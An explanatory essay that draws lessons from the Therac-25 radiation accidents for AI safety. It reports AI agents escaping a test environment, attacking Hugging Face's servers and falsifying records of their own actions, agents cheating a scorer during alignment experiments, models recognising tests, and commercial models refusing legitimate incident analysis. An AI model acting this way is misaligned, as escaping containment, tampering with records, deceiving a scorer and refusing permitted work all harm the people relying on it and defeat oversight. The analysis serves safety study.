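| 13 June 1986 | Six items, including the Tyler correction and a circuit to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse |
| 12 November 1986 | Twelve more software changes and a test plan |
| 22 December 1986 | A full stop after dose faults, clearer error messages and a wider test plan |
| 5 March 1987 | Additions after the Yakima overdose, including a hardware interlock for the turntable |
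| 1 May 1987 | Changes in response to the FDA and the machine's users |
| 21 July 1987 | The final plan, with more than 20 changes to hardware and software |

Much of the delay came from the FDA's requests for evidence that the repairs worked and had not broken anything else. Programmers check for new faults by rerunning old tests after every change, which is called regression testing. In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that "no single test plan and report exists for the software". An FDA reviewer noted in October that AECL had not shown that the corrections left other functions intact. In December the agency insisted on rigorous testing after every future modification.

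The plan was still under review when the counter fault injured the second Yakima patient on 17 January 1987. AECL's claim that the changes already planned would have prevented this overdose is doubtful, at least for the new circuit, which relied on the ion chambers, because the field-light position had no ion chamber. Another item in the plan might have helped, but the FDA judged the plan insufficient in February and asked for the turntable interlock.

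Leveson and Turner conclude from this history that "there will always be another bug". AECL's own work supports them. In June 1987, after four revisions of the plan, the company's new safety analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the plan did not cover, including the one that scanned the electron beam.

According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA reviewer found that AECL's test data for the Tyler correction seemed to prove the opposite of what AECL claimed, because editing the beam type had no effect. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and said that its manager and others had seen the machine work properly. The repair was probably fine, but AECL had not noticed that the data it sent to the FDA indicated a failure.

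### What a proof about the Therac-25 covers

Engineers can sometimes do better than testing by proving that a design obeys a rule. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* shows how this works on a simplified Therac-25 with three parts: a terminal, a beam and a turntable. Each part has a handful of states, and actions such as keystrokes move it from one to another. The safety rule is

G(XFIRED → FLATMODE)

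where G means "at every moment". Whenever an X-ray beam has just fired, the turntable must have its filter, which the study calls a flattener, in place. A program called a model checker searches every combination of states that the design can reach for one that breaks the rule.

The faulty design passes this check as long as the operator chooses a beam, presses Enter, waits for "beam ready" and fires. An engineer who stopped there would have had a valid proof that the Therac-25 was safe, but the proof would assume that operators never go back to correct a mistake.

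The study therefore adds actions outside the normal sequence and calculates which of them each machine can tolerate. The modelled Therac-20 has an extra state in which the beam waits for the turntable. The modelled Therac-25 lacks this state, so an operator can type "e", move the cursor up, type "x" and fire an X-ray beam before the filter is in place. The operator at Tyler made the opposite correction, from "x" to "e", so the model reproduces the deadly combination of beam and turntable position but not the exact accident.

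The researchers repair the design by making the terminal ignore all keystrokes after the "beam ready" message appears until the turntable is in place. According to their tool, the repaired Therac-25 is exactly as tolerant of unexpected actions as the Therac-20. This is stronger evidence than many successful tests, because the tool checks every possible sequence of the modelled actions.

This evidence applies only to the model, which has no magnets and no one-byte counter. A program could match the corrected design and still skip its position check on every 256th pass. The correction also depends on the software having the turntable's correct position, which it did not have at Yakima. Comparing keystrokes cannot measure the advantage of the real Therac-20's mechanical interlocks.

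The number of cases is another obstacle. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* gives the example of a factory cell with six states and three actions. There are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conceivable steps from one state to another, and seven belong to normal operation. Any of the other 101 might or might not occur, which makes

2¹⁰¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁰

possible sets of deviations. To shorten the list, the study asks a language model which deviations could physically happen, and then checks only those.

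For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 suggested nine deviations, and the researchers judged six of them feasible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested 21, of which they judged eight feasible. Five feasible deviations appeared on both lists, so there were at least nine in total. GPT-5.2 missed at least three of them and Claude at least one. The proof is still correct for the deviations on the list, but it doesn't cover any that the language model left out, a weakness similar to one in AECL's 1983 fault tree.

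### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it. A common question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image close to a given one. In symbols, the verifier tries to prove that

label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and ε is the largest change allowed. No one could test all these images, but arithmetic with ranges can sometimes settle the question. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2x₁ is between 1.8 and 2.2, and the unit's output has to be between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier carries such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete.

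The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, until they are too loose to prove anything. A verifier can tighten them by treating the case where a unit outputs zero separately from the case where it does not. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In 2017 researchers proved properties of networks with 300 of these units each, built for an experimental system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network could have had about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the researchers' method ruled out most of them without checking each one. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, mostly to prove that small changes to an image do not change its classification.

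Stating what to prove about a language model may be harder than dealing with its billions of weights. The collision networks had five inputs with a physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer could write down a rule like "do not report that all is clear when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching". Nobody knows how to write "do not flatter the user" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so somebody has to redo it if the developer retrains the network.

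### Why retraining can break something else

Developers can sometimes repair a model without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or going back to an older version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. To remove a fault from the model itself, they normally have to train it further.

Training a network to correct one mistake can cause new ones. Suppose a tiny network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. On question A, with inputs (1, 1), it answers 2, but the right answer is 1. On question B, with inputs (1, 0), it correctly answers 1. The developer then trains it on A alone. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so training lowers each to 0.5. The network now gets A right, but its answer to B, which also depends on w₁, has dropped to 0.5.

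If the developer trains on both questions, weights of 1 and 0 answer both correctly. But nobody thought to include question C, with the inputs (0, 1), and the repair changes its answer from 1 to 0. Large networks have far more room to fit all three questions, and in practice a repair often leaves most answers unchanged. Still, a regression test can only detect changes in behaviour that somebody has included in it.

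Ordinary software has regressions too, which is why the FDA kept asking AECL about them. But a programmer can usually trace which parts of a program use a variable and test those first, while the developer of a neural network has no comparable list of what to test.

### An experiment with ten kinds of failure

AI agents can now do some of this repair work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment in which agents were given ten kinds of failure to repair, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and revealing private information. The experiment was done at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude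 Opus 4.8.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude read the code to check that the method did not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the result before trying again.

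Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 had closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closed 75 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 50 per cent but the geometric mean would be zero. This discouraged agents from doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

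Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the same methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests. This is good evidence that the full method changed the models' behaviour rather than merely teaching them to pass particular tests.

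Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers tackled. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Picking the method with the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points, the top one would look around eight points better than it was.

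#### How well the experiment checked for side effects

The evaluator checked for damage to the model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, using one benchmark for each. It rejected a method only if the resulting model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. If both intervals extended two points either way, a loss of nearly four points would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also have harmed abilities they did not measure.

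A repair for one failure can worsen another. In the main experiment, the agents worked on one failure at a time, and a method could pass the evaluator even if it worsened some of the other nine. Chen and colleagues checked for this when they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet had to treat all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly worsened any of them, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware of being tested.

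In 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The early model had also already received some safety training, so the examples were not responsible for the whole score.

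A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a high score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as the best came from an attempt in which the monitor detected cheating. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

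AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, partly because optimisation favours the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using benchmarks to judge which repair works, but this limits them to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Malfunction 54 might also have been called "well-characterized" once Fritz Hager had shown AECL how to produce it, and the company could then correct the code and test the result. But the next patient was injured because of a different fault, in a counter, that nobody had identified.

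The experiment also did not test whether the repairs last. Developers often give a model much more training on other tasks, which could undo a repair just as a repair can break something else.

### Why the circuit transfers better than the code

AECL's corrections to its code changed particular instructions in one program, so they are of no direct use in repairing a neural network. The circuit that cuts off the beam is a more useful example, because it stops a dangerous pulse whatever fault caused it. The June 1986 plan also allowed only administrative staff to reset the circuit, so an operator could not override it with the "P" key.

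Ed Miller of the FDA gave the reason for this approach in 1987. Leveson and Turner quote him as writing that people had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on precise timing. Engineers therefore had to ensure that a software failure would not cause a catastrophe.

AECL's later safety analysis also allowed for software failures. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same article, reports that the company assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events. If eleven machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, that would mean

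11 × 2,000 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2

failures a year for each type of event. With numbers like that, AECL needed something besides correct code to protect patients. AECL installed the code corrections and the hardware together, so the machine's clean record after the refit cannot show how much each contributed.

A payment limit that an ordinary program enforces on an agent also remains in force after the developer retrains or replaces the model. The program is small enough for the kind of formal checking that works on a model of the Therac-25. The developer should still review the limit when the agent's model changes, since a more capable agent might find a way around it.

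The safeguard also has to cover every place where the harm can occur. AECL's new circuit depended on ion chambers, and one turntable position had none, so the turntable interlock had to cover that position. Similarly, a payment limit on one bank account doesn't stop the agent from overspending from another if it has the password. Where no simple limit exists, as with a chatbot that flatters people, the developer has to rely much more on retraining and on tests that may miss something.

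## Which dangers of AI have no counterpart in the Therac-25?

An interlock could guard against the Therac-25's worst hazard by checking one condition on the beam and the turntable, but no complete list of hazards exists for a general-purpose AI model. Other differences between the Therac-25 and AI systems also affect what its accidents teach about AI safety. The machine pursued no goal and could not recognise a test, nobody was tempted to misuse it, and only eleven copies existed.

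### Hazards that nobody can finish listing

Safety engineers define the losses they want to prevent and then look for ways the system could cause them, as Kroll and colleagues explain. The owner of a pharmacy's chatbot can do this fairly well, because the main losses are things like wrong doses and leaked records. The developer of the model behind the chatbot would also have to consider what it does for lawyers, lonely teenagers and people who want to build a weapon, and any list of possible losses will be incomplete.

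The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that companies set external limits on what a model can do, rather than base their controls on predictions of what it will do. The argument for interlocks is the same, and it applies better to agents than to chatbots.

The limits also have to hold. OpenAI foresaw that agents under test might reach the internet, so it ran them in closed-off environments. In July 2026 some of the agents got out anyway, by a route OpenAI had not foreseen.

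### Agents that keep trying

An AI agent chooses its actions to complete a task, so if something blocks one way of completing it, the agent may try another. The Therac-25's program did not search for alternatives in this way. After AECL disabled the cursor-up key in April 1986 to block one way of firing the wrong beam, the next overdose came nine months later from a different fault that was triggered by chance.

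Layers of protection are therefore worth less against an agent than against random faults. Suppose that each of three independent barriers gives way once in 1,000 tries. An accident that needs all three to fail at the same moment happens once in

1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion

tries. But an agent that gets past one barrier can keep what it has gained and start on the next, so on average it needs only

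1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000

tries. Extra barriers still slow the agent down and give staff more chances to notice it. But the reassuring number in the first calculation applies only if somebody detects each break and closes it before the agent moves on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that got out in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, though no person had told them to.

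According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently linked to tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The damage was small for the amount of access they had.

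METR is a non-profit that assesses AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the evidence about them comes from OpenAI.

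Some people see the incident as a new hazard from systems that pursue goals, while others see a familiar failure of containment, incentives and supervision.

#### Evidence for a new hazard

The agents were extremely persistent. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore

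(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with hard tasks probably also ran for longer and had more time to find the board, so persistence may not explain the whole difference.

The agents also got around a repair. On 4 July their heavy use brought down an internal server that hosted an earlier message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed one of the routes the agents had used, which incidentally wiped the board. On 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuilt server, agents set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

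Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. METR looked at 533 agents active on the board at the time and found that over 90 per cent quickly took part. In their reasoning, these agents mentioned the value of the research to the group and a general wish to help their "peers". Other agents declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), cautions that a verb like "believed" describes only the content of an agent's reasoning and implies nothing about a mind.

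METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring the test worked. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of setting up the board. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and most of their effort went into deceiving it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

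*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step of the incident, in which agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. This suggests that the first step was not a fluke, but it gives little evidence of how often agents would go on to attack another company.

#### Evidence for a familiar failure

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The staff who handled the server failure in July did not know what the earlier team had seen. Similarly, staff at each Therac-25 clinic knew about their own patient but not the others, although OpenAI's teams all worked for the same company.

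Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI also ran the test without some of its existing safeguards, including the instructions and controls it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning during the test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had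 improved the monitors with the incident in mind.

Training had encouraged some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways around a task, and some received rewards for it. *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Financiarul's Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then broke rules more readily in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

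The same article reports a criticism of the test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or somebody caught it cheating. If a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0 and the chance of cheating undetected is p, then admitting failure is worth 0 and cheating is worth p on average. With an extra penalty c for detected cheating, the value of cheating becomes

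p − (1 − p)c

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, for instance, cheating pays only if it goes undetected more than 80 per cent of the time. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one cause of the attack. But a test score does not normally change a model's weights, so this explanation also requires that earlier training had taught the model to pursue scores.

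The security flaws were mostly ordinary. *Ordinary Weaknesses, Machine-Speed Consequences* (Hall, 2026), a consultant's analysis, reports that Hugging Face's engineers called the individual weaknesses familiar and thought a skilled person could have exploited them. The difference was the scale, with about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

#### What each explanation leaves out

Poor supervision explains why nobody stopped the attack, but it doesn't explain why the attack began. A badly supervised Therac-25 could kill a patient, but it could not have spent days looking for a way into another hospital's computers. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the difference was the models' capability. The hazard was therefore at least partly new, although OpenAI could have controlled it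 much better with safeguards it already had. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI similarly concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Lemieux and Abouzeid disagree, arguing that such behaviour comes from organisations' failure to set and enforce constraints "rather than from an inherent property of the agent". However, they count the rewards used in training among those constraints. If bad rewards give a model a habit of getting around obstacles, the organisation is to blame, but the habit is in the model's weights and may appear wherever somebody uses it. They also say that their study shows only that their explanation is plausible, because they worked from incidents that companies had chosen to disclose.

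California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision. IBTimes UK reports that he also alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these claims. If the higher number is right, outsiders who study only the published incidents miss most of them, just as they missed the Medicare break-in until OpenAI disclosed it.

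### When a model recognises a test

The Therac-25 had a service mode, but a person had to select it. Its program could not detect whether a patient or a measuring instrument lay under the beam, so a physicist could learn what the machine would do to a patient by repeating the right keystrokes with no patient there.

A language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, for instance because a test question looks artificial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. This awareness made them less likely to act covertly. Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test if a programmer writes it to, as Volkswagen's did when it detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' pollution only then. A language model can do this without anyone programming it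 to, so reading the code will not reveal the behavior.

Test results are worth less if models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises a share r of them. Only the other n(1 − r) tests provide any evidence about ordinary use. The upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour after n clean tests, which was about 3/n, then becomes

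3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 10,000 clean tests (r = 0.9), the limit rises from 0.03 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The tester also does not know r, because a model may recognise a test even when its output does not mention it.

In the Hugging Face incident, however, the agents reasoned constantly about how OpenAI would score their test, and they behaved worse because of it. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of those records. METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They made little effort to hide their reasoning, which is why investigators could learn so much from it.

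Developers could lose this advantage by using it carelessly. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising models for their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a developer trains a model until it stops writing about cheating, the model may still cheat without writing about it.

A model can also mistake ordinary use for a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four incidents at Anthropic in which models reached real systems during exercises, although their instructions said they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. A model told that it has no internet access could reasonably treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise, so its instructions need to be accurate.

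### Harm on purpose

People can use AI to cause harm deliberately, which nobody did with the Therac-25. AECL could design for mistakes and broken parts because the operator wanted the patient to receive the right dose. A chatbot's user may want a harmful answer and keep rewording the question until the chatbot gives it. Testing the chatbot with ordinary questions is then a poor way to measure the risk, because the user is looking for questions that the testers missed.

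Deciding what to block is also harder with AI. No patient benefits from a full-strength beam without a filter, so a correct interlock on the Therac-25 never prevents a useful treatment. But the same information about a cyberattack can help a criminal or a victim. Hall reports that when Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the break-in, the models refused much of the work because their safety rules did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The staff instead used a model with published weights on their own computers. An attacker could do the same, and no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

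Concern about misuse also helped cause the incident. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do, so that it could choose the right safeguards for the public versions. AECL could safely test a full-strength beam by leaving the treatment table empty, but testing an agent's ability to attack software is risky if the test environment fails to contain the agent.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) relays a warning from Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, that malicious people will soon deploy swarms of agents deliberately and give them advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones with published weights, to reach comparable abilities soon. An agent developer with excellent safeguards of its own might then still have to protect its systems against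 other people's agents.

### One flaw in many copies

The counter fault that injured the second Yakima patient was presumably on all eleven machines, so a flaw that many copies share is not new. But the number of copies affects how quickly a rare flaw does harm. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. If each Therac-25 gave 20 treatments a working day, the eleven machines together would give 220, and the fault would appear about once in

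1,000,000 / 220 ≈ 4,500 working days

or 18 years. If a billion people each used a chatbot once a day, a fault with the same rate would appear 1,000 times a day.

Scale also has advantages. A thousand failures a day give a developer far more evidence than AECL had from six overdoses, if people notice them. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic update. But a bad update would reach everyone just as fast. Kroll and colleagues give an example from ordinary software, in which a faulty update to a popular security product stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets.

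In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents shared what they found, which Therac-25 machines could not do. A mistake at Tyler had no effect on the machine at Yakima. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can find a way out of its environment. If 1,000 agents work separately, about one gets out, but if they share a message board, all of them might, so testing a single agent reveals little about this risk. After one of OpenAI's agents had found a way into Hugging Face and another had reproduced it and posted it on their message board, hundreds of agents joined the attack.

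### How new is AI?

Kroll and colleagues argue that complex software has always surprised people, and that unexpected behaviour is not evidence of inherently new capabilities. They reject the assumption that AI is a "completely novel or alien technology" that needs entirely new safety methods, a view they attribute to Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. They also reject discussions of risk "from AI" that draw attention away from the organisations and settings in which harm arises.

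This description is unfair to at least some of these writers. Hendrycks co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws on Challenger and Chernobyl. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, compares the problem with computer security, an established field. He does think that ordinary engineering habits fall short, and his reason is more specific than novelty. Somebody who builds a bridge needs to find one design that stays up:

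there is a design d such that d stands

Somebody who protects a computer needs a design that survives everything an attacker might think of:

there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d withstands a

The second problem is harder to solve, and a solution is harder to confirm, because the next attack could succeed even if all earlier ones failed. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI creates a similar problem even without a human attacker, because the system itself searches for whatever best satisfies its goal. Anyone who predicts that it will do what its developers want is implicitly claiming that nothing else it could do would satisfy the goal better.

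His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward. Its designer imagined that people would control the reward and use it to train the agent. But AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of it, and doing so would not be a malfunction.

OpenAI's agents partly fit this argument, since they put more effort into fooling the scorer than into solving their tasks. Unlike AIXI, though, they were not perfect maximisers. They misunderstood the scorer, got in each other's way and sometimes refused to take part. The incident is good evidence that agents can search for loopholes that nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that they will pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences.

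System safety is also better prepared for this than a comparison with the Therac-25's turntable suggests, because it has always dealt with parts of a system that have goals of their own, namely people, who work around rules under pressure. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 theory that people who have a strong goal and no legitimate way to reach it tend to invent another way. They recommend feasible goals and an approved way to stop, which would suit an agent with an impossible task. They also expect theories about opportunities and controls to carry over to AI more readily than theories that depend on human feelings or social ties. For example, fear of prison may make an employee hesitate to break into another company, but it is not a reliable restraint on an agent.

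An article from the Foundation for American Innovation compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student released to measure the size of the internet and that spread to about a tenth of the machines on it. The worm shows that software without a goal can also get out of control, but its author wrote the instructions that made it spread, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The article calls both incidents "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex systems make practically inevitable. This label is too generous to OpenAI, which had warnings in May and June and monitors that it could have switched on.

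Investigators of AI accidents will need to ask some questions that nobody had to ask about the Therac-25. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training produced them.

If Kroll and colleagues are right, better-run organisations should be able to make such incidents rare, but if Yudkowsky is right, more capable models will keep finding ways around improved defences. IBTimes UK describes an early test of these predictions, an incident on 20 September 2026 that California cites in its lawsuit. OpenAI had strengthened its security by then, but an agent allegedly escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Yudkowsky would expect such an escape, but a better-run organisation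 could have avoided the two-hour delay.
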